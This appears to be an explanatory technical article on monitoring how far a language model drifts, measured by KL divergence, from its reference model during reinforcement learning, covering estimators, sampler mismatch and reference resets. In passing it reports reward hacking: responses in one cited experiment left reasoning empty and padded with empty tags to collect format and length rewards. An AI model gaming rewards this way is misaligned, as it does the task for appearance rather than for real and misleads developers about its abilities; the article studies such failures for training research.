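# Monitoring how far a language model drifts from its reference model during reinforcement learning

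## Policies, reference models and drift

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a stage of language model training that comes after pretraining on a large body of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. In RL fine-tuning, the model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure grades them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers use RL to make chat assistants more helpful and to improve models at mathematics, programming and using software tools.

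A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Sampling one token after another produces a response, so the model also defines a probability distribution over whole responses to a prompt. The policy, written π, is this distribution for the model being trained. Changes in the policy are measured against a fixed reference model, π_ref, which is usually a copy of the model from the start of RL. Drift is any change in the policy's output distribution relative to the reference model, whether or not the change is desirable.

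### One step of training

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, which is 77. In a training step, the software samples several responses to such a prompt, called rollouts, from the policy. If two of four rollouts end in 77, a scoring function gives those two a reward of 1 and the others 0. Many algorithms then subtract the average reward for the prompt, here 0.5, from each reward, which leaves +0.5 for the correct responses and −0.5 for the wrong ones. The update raises the log-probability of the correct responses and lowers that of the wrong ones. The next step samples from the slightly altered policy.

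A short program can compute the reward in this example by extracting the final answer and comparing it with the known one. For code, the program can run unit tests instead. No such program exists for a prompt like "explain opportunity cost", where the quality of an answer depends on its clarity and helpfulness. For these tasks, developers train a second network, a reward model, to predict human judgements. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed labellers four continuations of a text, asked which was best, and trained a reward model to score the chosen one highest.

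The difference matters for drift because a reward model is reliable only on text resembling its training data. If that data came from the reference model, the scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from it. A checker doesn't have this limit, since 77 is the right answer however the response reaches it, but it does have gaps. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) used rule-based rewards, and some responses in its experiments left the reasoning section empty but still satisfied the format. After the researchers added a reward for length, some responses earned it by adding more empty tags.

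### KL divergence and entropy

The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same set of outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log [P(i) / Q(i)]

It is an average of log-ratios, with P supplying the weights. It equals zero when the two distributions are identical and is positive otherwise, although individual log-ratios can be negative. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy needs only one distribution and measures how uncertain its outcome is:

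H(P) = −Σ P(i) log P(i)

Take a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after some training the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The log-ratio of policy to reference is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 for A and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 for B. Weighting these by the policy's own probabilities gives the policy-to-reference KL:

KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368 nats

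Weighting by the reference model's probabilities, with the signs reversed, gives the reference-to-policy KL:

KL(π_ref‖π) = −0.5 × 0.588 + 0.5 × 1.609 = 0.511 nats

Most papers call the first quantity reverse KL and the second forward KL. The two can differ widely. If training pushes the policy on to (0.999, 0.001), the policy-to-reference KL rises only to 0.685 nats, and against this reference it can never exceed log 2, or 0.693. The reference-to-policy KL rises to 2.76 nats and has no upper bound, because half of its weight is on a token to which the policy now gives almost no probability. The policy-to-reference KL becomes large when the policy favours outputs to which the reference model gives very low probability.

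Entropy can stay flat while a policy drifts far from its reference model. In the original example, entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.325 nats, and this fall of 0.368 equals the policy-to-reference KL only because the reference model is uniform. If the reference model were (0.9, 0.1) and the policy became (0.1, 0.9), entropy would be 0.325 nats before and after, but the policy-to-reference KL would be 1.758 nats.

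### From tokens to whole responses

A real response contains many tokens. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what precedes it, so its log-probability is a sum:

log π(y|x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | h_t)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, y_t its token at position t, and h_t the prompt together with the tokens before that position. Subtracting the same sum for the reference model shows that a response's log-ratio is the sum of its token log-ratios. Averaging over responses sampled from the policy then gives the rule that most monitoring code relies on, and which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use as the basis of an estimator:

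KL(π‖π_ref) = E [ Σ_t KL( π(·|h_t) ‖ π_ref(·|h_t) ) ]

The KL over responses is the expected sum of the token KLs. For example, suppose both models write responses of exactly two tokens from the two-token vocabulary, with the probabilities above at each position. The policy writes AA with probability 0.81, and that response has a log-ratio of 1.176. The two mixed responses have a combined probability of 0.18 and a log-ratio of −1.022 each. BB has a probability of 0.01 and a log-ratio of −3.219. The weighted average is 0.736 nats, twice the token KL of 0.368.

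The expectation is taken over text that the policy generates, so a disagreement between the models in a context the policy never reaches adds nothing to the total. The total also grows with the length of the response. Ziegler and colleagues trained one policy to a KL of 10 nats on continuations of 24 tokens, or about 0.42 nats per token. A reasoning model that writes 1,000 tokens reaches the same total at 0.01 nats per token. A reported KL value is therefore hard to interpret unless it is labeled "per token" or "per response".

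The KL at a single position can be computed exactly because the vocabulary is finite. Computing the KL over full responses exactly would require summing over every possible string, so in practice people estimate it from samples.

### The penalised objective

KL entered language-model training as part of the objective as well as a gauge. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward of each response, equal to a coefficient β times the response's log-ratio. On average this amounts to maximising

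E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where r is the reward. They gave several purposes for the term. It works against a loss of entropy, it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is valid, and in their style tasks it kept the text coherent and on topic, which the labellers had not been asked to judge. Many implementations spread the penalty over the response. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, each token carries its own log-ratio penalty and the reward arrives at the end.

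The objective has an exact solution. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Now define a new distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The quantity to minimise becomes KL(π‖π*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. So π* is the optimum. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course based on the textbook, calls it the "reward-tilted reference": take the reference model, multiply the probability of each response by exp(r/β), and renormalise. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the same formula as an instance of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

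In the two-token example, let A earn a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. The optimum then depends on β as follows.

| β | Probability of A at the optimum | Policy-to-reference KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 |
| 0.455 | 0.900 | 0.368 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.693 |

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model and gives the reward less influence. Only the ratio r/β enters the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. A value such as β = 0.05 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the rewards. The optimal policy gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference model. Responses that earn the same reward, as all correct answers do under a simple checker, keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model.

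A training run may not reach π*. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap from the optimum after two million sampled continuations, though further training largely closed it. They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, so knowing β does not replace measuring the drift. Because of this variation, they adjusted β during training in some experiments to reach a chosen KL.

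### Why people track drift

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) lists the problems that the penalty is meant to limit: degraded language, overoptimisation (the proxy reward keeps rising while actual quality falls) and the loss of earlier abilities.

Garbled text is the easiest sign of drift to see. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to score well on a classifier of positive sentiment, without a penalty for drift, and its continuations included strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly". Milder problems can accompany real gains. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero reasoned well after RL but wrote text that was hard to read and mixed languages.

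Lost abilities are harder to notice because they lie outside the task being rewarded. *APO* (2025) compared training with and without a KL penalty on models that process images and text. Without the penalty, the model did better at most steps on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, but consistently worse on general benchmarks. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that the amount of forgetting can be predicted from the reference-to-policy KL measured on the new task alone. A quadratic curve in KL explained 96 per cent of the variance in forgetting in a toy image-classification setting and 71 per cent in language models. The relation looks weaker in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which reports a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. A straight-line fit with that correlation would explain about 27 per cent of the variance, and a larger KL did not always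 go with more forgetting.

Some drift is necessary, because a policy with zero KL from its reference model has learned nothing. We can calculate the least drift that a task requires. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly a quarter of the time. The closest policy that always answers correctly keeps the reference model's correct responses in their original relative proportions and drops the rest. Its KL from the reference model is log 4, or 1.386 nats, which is the minimum for any policy with a perfect score on that question.

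For the same reason, many developers of reasoning models no longer penalise drift. *DAPO* (2025), a published training recipe, omits the KL term on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning can diverge far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary. Lambert shows a run of the OLMo-2-7B model with β = 0 in which reward climbs over about a million episodes while KL rises and then fluctuates, and calls this a healthy shape. However, the visual-spatial experiments mentioned above collapsed easily without a penalty, and a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty to stabilise training and sustain entropy, and resets the reference model when the KL term begins to dominate the loss. In TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe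 but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0.

Staying close to natural language doesn't guarantee good outputs, either. A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code once flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The penalty still kept the text fluent, but the reward now favoured whatever labellers rated lowest, and the model soon produced only sexually explicit continuations. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished.

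### Direct and indirect evidence

Drift can be measured directly by comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to the same text. The simplest method is to sample responses from the policy, compute the log-probability that each model gives to every sampled token, and subtract one from the other. This requires both models, or log-probabilities saved from both. A run with β = 0 can still log KL, as the OLMo run did, if the software keeps a reference model in memory, but some software does not. According to Lambert, the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 include no reference policy, so training does not produce a KL curve as a by-product.

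In such cases, only indirect evidence remains: the reward curve, the length of responses, benchmark scores, and any saved outputs. Drift affects all of these, but so do other things, and quite different amounts of drift can leave them looking the same. Suppose that in the two-token example both A and B earn a reward of 1. The policy can then move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), or even to (1, 0), while the reward curve stays flat. Shenfeld and colleagues built their toy task on this property. A network had to classify a handwritten digit as odd or even, and it could answer with any digit of the right parity, so many different output distributions scored equally well. In their language models too, RL and SFT could reach the same accuracy on a new task, but the SFT model typically ended much further from the starting model and forgot more.

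Even when measured directly, KL gives only the size of a change, not what changed. For example, the policies (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) over options A and B both have a KL of 0.368 nats from a uniform reference, though the first prefers A and the second prefers B. Somebody still has to read the outputs and test the model to find out what changed.

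## Choosing which models and prompts to compare

A KL value depends on the two models being compared, the set of prompts, and the model that generated the responses. Reports often omit these details. A single training run can produce several quantities called KL, and one can stay flat while another rises.

### Three quantities called KL

Large RL systems usually run the language model in two programs. The sampler, an inference engine such as vLLM, writes the rollouts. The trainer reads those rollouts, computes the probability of each token and updates the weights. At intervals it copies the new weights to the sampler. This arrangement allows three comparisons:

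- Drift compares the current policy with the reference model.
- Update KL compares the current policy with the policy that wrote the rollouts. It reflects the size of the updates made since then. It also reflects staleness, the number of updates by which the sampler's weights lag behind the trainer's.
- Sampler mismatch compares the sampler with the trainer when both hold the same weights. It would be zero if the two programs did identical arithmetic.

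In the earlier two-token vocabulary, the reference model gives A a probability of 0.5. The policy that generated the latest rollouts gives A a probability of 0.88 in the trainer and 0.87 in the sampler, and the next update raises the trainer's probability to 0.90.

| Quantity | Probabilities of A | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | 0.90 against 0.50 | 0.368 |
| Update KL | 0.90 against 0.88 | 0.0020 |
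| Sampler mismatch | 0.87 against 0.88 | 0.0005 |

Drift can be large even when each update KL is small. Suppose P(A) rises from 0.5 to 0.9 over twenty updates, each raising the log-odds of A, log[P(A)/P(B)], by the same amount. Each update has a KL of at most 0.0016 nats, and their sum is 0.022 nats. The drift at the end is 0.368 nats, about seventeen times that sum.

It isn't always clear which KL divergence a paper is describing. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) use a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the sampler's older copy of it, which was up to 400 updates old in their code experiments. They point out that this is not the usual penalty and that they don't penalise divergence from a reference model. Their objective is therefore "KL-regularised" but doesn't limit drift from the starting model.

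Papers also use the word "drift" to mean different things. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) uses it for a bias that sampler mismatch adds to each update. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a "drift term" measures the distance between one policy and the next.

### Where sampler mismatch comes from

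Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. Marek and Ryabinin give an example in a four-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2, because the format cannot represent 2.5.

The sampler and the trainer add numbers in different orders because the sampler writes one token at a time, while the trainer processes all positions of a finished response in parallel. Even when the two programs call the same routines, their arrays have different shapes, so the routines split up the sums differently. Often the programs use different routines or numerical precision, or one has a bug that the other lacks. The small differences pass through every layer of the network and change the token probabilities.

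Most of the resulting gaps are tiny. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tracked them through a training run of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The average gap in token log-probability stayed small in every batch, but the largest gaps came close to 1.0, meaning one program gave the token about 2.7 times the probability the other did. In one example from the larger Qwen3-8B, the sampler continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer, with the same weights, gave the highest probability to a colon followed by a line break.

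An average hides the few tokens where the gap is large. If 999 tokens of a response have a gap of 0.001 and one has a gap of 1.0, the mean is only 0.002. It is therefore useful to log the maximum or a high percentile as well.

The gaps are larger in mixture-of-experts models, where each layer sends a token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. A tiny numerical difference can change which experts a layer selects. In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) loaded identical weights into both programs and compared about 12 million sampled tokens for each of two models. They measured the gaps in log-odds because a numerical difference barely changes the probability of a token that is almost certain.

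| | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Gap exceeded by 0.1% of tokens | 0.693 | 2.044 |
| Share of tokens with a gap above 1 | 0.028% | 1.13% |
| Largest gap | 2.13 | 19.38 |

In a response of 1,000 tokens, the mixture-of-experts model would have about eleven gaps above 1, while the dense model would have one in every three or four such responses. The models also differ in size, so architecture may not explain the whole contrast. But in a smaller sample of 6,000 positions, Yu and colleagues found that the two programs chose the same experts at all 24 layers only 8 per cent of the time. Even at those positions, the spread of the gaps was about three times that of the dense model, possibly because the programs had already disagreed earlier in the response.

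### From small gaps to collapse

In most failed runs, sampler mismatch is only one of several possible causes. The zero-mismatch study isolated it by running the same training with vLLM and with VeXact, a sampler built for the study that reproduces the trainer's log-probabilities bit for bit. Both runs used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch, so stale rollouts could not affect the result.

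With vLLM, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters improved at first but began to deteriorate after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its validation reward from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same model kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and a validation reward of 0.534. Only the sampler differed between the runs, so this is good evidence that mismatch alone can ruin training.

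Marek and Ryabinin explain how a small bias could grow. Suppose the model chooses between tokens A and B, and every response earns a reward of 1. The trainer gives A a probability of 0.50, but the sampler draws it with probability 0.52. Each A pushes the log-odds of A up by an amount proportional to 0.5, and each B pushes them down by the same amount. The average push is 0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.02, so the trainer raises the probability of A. If the sampler still favours A slightly after receiving the new weights, the next update pushes the same way again. The policy then moves away from the reference model although both tokens earn the same reward. Subtracting the average reward cancels the push in this example, but only reduces it in longer responses, because some partial responses have higher expected rewards than others.

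Mismatch does not always cause trouble before a run ends. When Marek and Ryabinin stored a 30-billion-parameter sampler at slightly reduced precision, training stayed stable for 800 steps without any correction. They struggled to find natural settings with enough mismatch to tell the best corrections apart.

The update KL can fail to reveal the problem at all. The zero-mismatch study also trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, a common algorithm that makes several updates per batch and rewards each response relative to others for the same prompt. With vLLM, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, yet the update KL stayed nearly flat for 700 steps, close to its level in the healthy VeXact run. The trainer had recomputed the old probabilities itself, so both sides of the comparison came from the trainer and not the sampler. When the researchers used the sampler's recorded probabilities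 instead, the KL rose noticeably, but that figure combines update size with mismatch.

Mismatch can also change during a run, so a clean check at the start doesn't cover the rest of it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics and found that the gap between the two programs began to widen at around step 300, as validation accuracy collapsed. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth suppressed the widening, which suggests that the gap isn't only fixed rounding noise. They suspect that training moves the weights into regions where rounding errors matter more.

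### Checking the measurement

Before the first update, the policy and the starting model have the same weights, so the drift must be zero. If the same program scores both models on the same batches, every token's log-ratio should be zero, apart from rounding noise. A larger value usually comes from loading the wrong checkpoint, using a different prompt template, or leaving dropout (which randomly switches off units during training) on for one of the models.

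A common shortcut causes a subtler error. The sampler has already computed log-probabilities for its own tokens, so the software may reuse them for the policy and let the trainer score only the reference model. Write q for the sampler's distribution and p for the trainer's at the same weights. Averaged over the sampler's tokens, the two ways of computing drift differ by exactly the mismatch:

E_q[log q − log π_ref] − E_q[log p − log π_ref] = KL(q‖p)

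At step 0, where p equals π_ref, the shortcut gives KL(q‖p) instead of zero. When the log-probability gaps between q and p are small, this is about half their mean square, so gaps with a typical size of 0.1 add about 0.005 nats per token. That is half the total drift of 0.01 nats per token for the reasoning model in the earlier example. Scoring both models in one program avoids this error.

Sampling temperature can produce a similar false reading. *Scaling Up RL* generated rollouts at a temperature of 1.2, which flattens the distribution. If the trainer gives A a probability of 0.9, the sampler at that temperature draws A with a probability of 0.862. Code that compares the sampler's adjusted log-probabilities with the trainer's unadjusted ones will show a divergence of 0.007 nats per token between the model and itself. Removing the adjustment from the log-probabilities helps only partly,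 because the samples still come from the flattened distribution, and measuring the policy at temperature 1 requires samples drawn at temperature 1.

The mismatch can be measured directly by loading one checkpoint into both programs and using each to score the same saved tokens. Yu and colleagues' detailed version covered 24 positions in each of 250 responses per model and took about eight minutes on four A100 GPUs. Zhang and colleagues' result is a reason to repeat the check on later checkpoints. The check should include absolute gaps as well as signed ones, since positive and negative gaps cancel in an average.

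A measured drift of zero can also result from an error. If the reference model mistakenly shares memory with the policy, the two change together and the KL stays at zero throughout training. A sudden fall to zero after a restart usually means the software loaded the latest checkpoint as the reference.

### Which reference model

The usual reference is the model at the start of RL, and drift from it shows what RL changed. The pretrained model is a better reference for measuring the combined effect of SFT and RL. The choice can change the result considerably. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the pretrained model gives the first a probability of 0.9. SFT lowers this to 0.5, and RL brings it back to 0.9. The policy has then moved 0.368 nats from the model at the start of RL but zero nats from the pretrained model. A pretrained model may also give very low probability to the formatting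 of a chat response, so a few formatting tokens can account for much of the KL.

Runs differ in which model they start from and which they use as the reference. *Scaling Up RL* began from a model already trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, so its KL doesn't include what that earlier training changed. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) note in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* that the reference is often, but not necessarily, the model before fine-tuning. In some of their runs, it is a sharpened version of that model, made by raising the original probabilities to a power and renormalising. For example, squaring (0.9, 0.1) and renormalising gives about (0.988, 0.012), so a policy that starts at (0.9, 0.1) is 0.127 nats from its reference before training begins. In a run like this, the step-0 check should test for that value rather than zero.

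#### Resetting the reference during training

Some developers replace the reference model during the run to stop the KL term from dominating the loss. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later additions, describes how ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning, 2025) does this. Training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps, so ProRL periodically copies the current policy into the reference and resets the optimiser's running averages of past gradients.

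*Scaling Up RL* used such resets across eight successive runs, usually when validation scores fell or stopped improving. The clearest case is the second run, where validation scores rose again after the first run had ended with instability and falling scores. The other settings were unchanged, but the optimiser was reset at the same time, so the effect of the new reference can't be separated from the effect of the optimiser reset. Several later runs also changed the data, the reward or the number of rollouts.

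*ARMOR* (2026) offers a more direct comparison. Resets after 80, 120 or 160 steps all led to higher peak performance than no reset. Starting from a reference saved at peak performance also gave a much better final result than starting from one saved after performance had dropped.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for these gains. With a fixed reference, the policy can get close to the best reward only if the penalty is weak, but a weak penalty allows large harmful movements along the way. With resets, each stage can use a strong penalty and move only a short distance, and the stages together can still reach the best reward.

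Resets complicate monitoring because each one returns the logged KL to zero. In the two-token example, if A earns a reward of 1, B earns 0, β is 1, and each stage reaches its exact optimum before a reset, then every stage multiplies the odds of A by e.

| End of stage | Probability of A | Logged KL, from latest reference (nats) | KL from original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
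| 2 | 0.881 | 0.067 | 0.328 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.031 | 0.502 |

The logged values shrink from stage to stage while the policy keeps moving away from the original. In general, k such stages reach the same policy as a single stage with β divided by k, so the penalty holds the policy to the original much less tightly than the β in the configuration file implies.

Adding up the logged values does not recover the total. Here they sum to 0.209 nats, less than half the true 0.502. The sum can also be too large. If one stage moves the policy from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) and the next moves it back, the stage KLs are 0.368 and 0.511, but the policy ends exactly where it began. For an original model π₀ and two later policies π₁ and π₂, the correct relation is

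KL(π₂‖π₀) = KL(π₂‖π₁) + E_π₂[ log π₁ − log π₀ ]

The last term uses samples from π₂, whereas the KL logged at the end of the first stage used samples from π₁. Computing the last term requires the original model, so a project that resets its reference needs to keep the original weights and log drift from them separately.

When the reward comes from a reward model, there is a further reason to keep the original model. A reset lets the policy move away from the reward model's training data without a growing penalty, which might make the scores less accurate. Distance from the original model is at best a rough guide to the reward's reliability, though. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) found that resets on a summarisation task led to policies on which the reward model was more accurate.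 The paper attributes this to flatter regions of the reward, where small changes to the policy alter the score less.

### Which prompts

The KL defined in the previous section is for a single prompt. A reported value is an average over many prompts, so changing the prompts can change the average even when the model stays the same.

Training prompts need the least extra computation, because the rollouts already exist. They are also the prompts on which the KL penalty acts. However, the mix of prompts often changes during training. *Scaling Up RL* discarded prompts that the model always got right or always got wrong, since identical rewards within a group give no learning signal. As the model improves, it masters some prompts and begins to solve others, so the retained set changes. If the software computes KL after this filter, part of the curve reflects the changing selection. Its third run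 added instruction-following tasks, and its eighth doubled the maximum length from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. A jump in KL at either point could come from these changes alone.

Using a fixed set of held-out prompts from the same kinds of task removes this problem, because every checkpoint answers the same questions in the same template. Drift on these prompts can also be compared with drift on a fixed sample of training prompts. If drift is much larger on the training prompts, the policy may have adapted to those particular questions. Similar drift on both sets suggests that the model has changed how it handles the task in general.

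Neither set measures drift outside the training tasks. RL on mathematics can change how a model writes an apology or summarises a news story, and a penalty averaged over mathematics prompts restrains such changes only indirectly. A third set should therefore contain ordinary requests unrelated to the training tasks. Measuring drift on these requests also helps check whether drift on the training task can predict lost abilities, a question discussed in the section on interpreting KL values.

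It's best to report the three sets separately, because a combined average depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a run drifts by 20 nats per response on mathematics and 2 on everything else. The average is 18.2 if 90 per cent of the prompts are mathematics, and 11 if half are. Within each set, it also helps to look at the distribution across prompts, since one prompt at 50 nats and 99 at zero have the same mean as a hundred prompts at 0.5.

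A few hundred prompts per set is a reasonable start, but more are needed if repeated measurements of one checkpoint vary too much. The template and any system prompt should also stay fixed, preferably as stored token sequences, because a small formatting change alters the context for both models.

### Fresh samples or fixed responses

The two directions of KL require different text. Policy-to-reference KL requires new responses sampled from each checkpoint, which both the checkpoint and the reference model then score. Reference-to-policy KL uses a fixed set of responses sampled from the reference model, so the reference model's scores need computing only once. Every checkpoint scores this same set, which makes differences between checkpoints less noisy.

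The two methods are sensitive to different changes. Suppose one policy learns a trick that earns reward and uses it in 10 per cent of its responses, while the reference model almost never uses it (probability e⁻⁵⁰). Another policy uses a useful approach in only one response in a million, compared with one in six for the reference model. In both cases the other responses keep their relative proportions.

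| Change | Policy-to-reference KL (nats) | Reference-to-policy KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy adopts a new trick | 4.67 | 0.105 |
| Policy abandons an old approach | 0.18 | 1.85 |

About one in ten fresh samples from the policy contains the trick, so someone can read those samples and see what it is. A fixed collection of responses from the reference model contains no examples of the trick, and the KL estimated from it rises only slightly, because the other responses have become a little less likely. Fresh samples don't contain the abandoned approach, and the policy-to-reference KL can't exceed log(6/5), or 0.18 nats, however thoroughly the policy drops it. The fixed collection still contains that approach in about a sixth of its responses, and the new policy gives each of these a very low probability.

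Loss of this kind can occur while reward is rising. Huang and colleagues constructed a training problem in which the starting model gives the best response with a probability of at least one in six. REINFORCE at first drives this probability almost to zero, even though average reward increases at every step, and then needs an enormous number of steps to recover. A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent this, because it pulls back strongly only after the best response has almost disappeared. This is a proof about a specially designed problem with exact gradients, so we know the failure is possible but we don't know how often it happens in practice. It is still a good reason to score some responses written by the reference model, ideally including correct solutions to hard problems.

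Old rollouts do not substitute for either kind of text. Their average log-ratio measures a policy's drift only if that policy generated them. Suppose the reference model generates two possible responses with probabilities (0.5, 0.5), and the policy now gives them probabilities (0.9, 0.1). On the reference model's responses, the average log-ratio of policy to reference is −0.511 nats. A true KL can't be negative, so a clearly negative average over a large sample is a sign that the text came from the wrong model. The risk is particularly high when rollouts are hundreds of updates old.

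If you can use only one method, fresh samples are the better default for finding unwanted new behaviour. Adding a fixed collection takes little extra effort.

### The cost of measuring drift

The reference model needs no gradients, but it must process every rollout in full. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), this can require substantial resources at scale. As a rule of thumb, reading or generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. Sampling and training together therefore take eight, and a reference pass adds two, a 25% increase. Running time usually increases by less, because generating tokens one at a time uses the hardware inefficiently. Storing a second copy of the weights also takes 60 GB of memory for a model with 30 billion parameters at two bytes each.

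When the objective includes a KL penalty, training already requires running the reference model, so the drift curve needs no extra model passes. Recipes without a penalty, among which Ackermann and colleagues cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo, would have to run the reference model solely to measure drift. This is one reason drift goes unmeasured in runs that have no penalty to limit it.

Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on dialogue and programming tasks and recorded KL from the starting model in every run, including those whose objective had no KL term. With a standard penalty, KL levelled off early and the reward stopped improving. With no constraint, the reward first rose and then dropped suddenly, while KL spiked. With their own method, in which the reference model corrects faulty responses and the policy learns from the corrections, KL and reward rose steadily together. KL was therefore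 high in both the best runs and the failed ones, and the reward curve was needed to tell them apart.

The remedy that uses the fewest computing resources is to score saved checkpoints during or after training. A small job loads a checkpoint, generates responses to the fixed prompts and stores the log-probability of each token. It then unloads the checkpoint, loads the reference model and scores the same tokens, so the two models never have to be in memory at the same time.

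The measurements require little text compared with the training run. With 500 prompts, one 1,000-token response to each, and twenty checkpoints, the reference model has 10 million tokens to score. *Scaling Up RL* sampled 16 responses for each of 256 prompts in most training steps, which is about 4 million tokens per step if responses average 1,000 tokens. The whole series of measurements would therefore cover fewer tokens than three of those steps.

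Offline scoring can still miss changes between checkpoints. In an unstable run, KL may spike and the policy may collapse in the 100 steps between one checkpoint and the next. Saving checkpoints more often helps, as does scoring a small random share of the rollouts every few steps during training. At a minimum, a project should keep the original weights, a regular series of checkpoints, the tokeniser, the prompt template and the sampling settings. Without the intermediate checkpoints, the project can measure how far the policy ended up from its starting point, but not when it moved.

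## Estimating KL divergence from samples

Once a job has sampled responses from a checkpoint and scored them with both models, several formulas can turn the two sets of log-probabilities into one KL estimate. These formulas differ greatly in how many samples they need, and common training settings can make all of them wrong. The choice of formula also affects training when the KL is used as a penalty, because a formula that estimates the KL accurately can still give the wrong gradient.

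### Why sampling is necessary

The exact KL has a term for every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens there are about 6 × 10⁵¹ possible responses of ten tokens. Amini and colleagues note that efficient exact algorithms exist for some simpler models, such as deterministic finite automata. An automaton has a limited number of internal states, so many beginnings of a text lead to the same state, and an algorithm can treat them together. This does not work for a neural language model, because it can give a different next-token distribution after every beginning.

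### Three estimators from two log-probabilities

Most training libraries use one of three formulas, which Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, named k1, k2 and k3. Each needs only the probability that the two models give to the sampled token. Write r for the ratio π_ref/π at that token:

k1 = −log r

k2 = (log r)² / 2

k3 = r − 1 − log r

k1 is simply the log-ratio of policy to reference, so its average over the policy's samples is the KL by definition. In statistical terms it is unbiased. Its weakness is noise. When the two models are close, positive and negative log-ratios nearly cancel, leaving a small average among much larger individual values.

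k2 and k3 both rely on the fact that the average of r over the policy's samples is 1:

E[r] = Σ π(i) × π_ref(i)/π(i) = Σ π_ref(i) = 1

If k1 is small, then r = exp(−k1) is roughly 1 − k1 + k1²/2. Averaging both sides gives 1 ≈ 1 − E[k1] + E[k1²]/2, so the average of k1 is close to the average of k2 = k1²/2. The approximation drops the cubic and higher terms, so k2 becomes biased as the models move apart.

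k3 takes k1 and adds r − 1. This has an average of zero, so k3 is unbiased too. It also tends to be negative when k1 is positive, which cancels some of the noise. Statisticians call such an addition a control variate. Any multiple of r − 1 would leave the average unchanged, but Schulman chose a multiple of one because log r is never greater than r − 1, so k3 can't be negative.

For the two-token policy (0.9, 0.1) and reference (0.5, 0.5), the estimators take these values:

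| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the policy samples A | 0.588 | 0.173 | 0.143 |
| Value if the policy samples B | −1.609 | 1.295 | 2.391 |
| Average | 0.368 | 0.285 | 0.368 |
| Standard deviation | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

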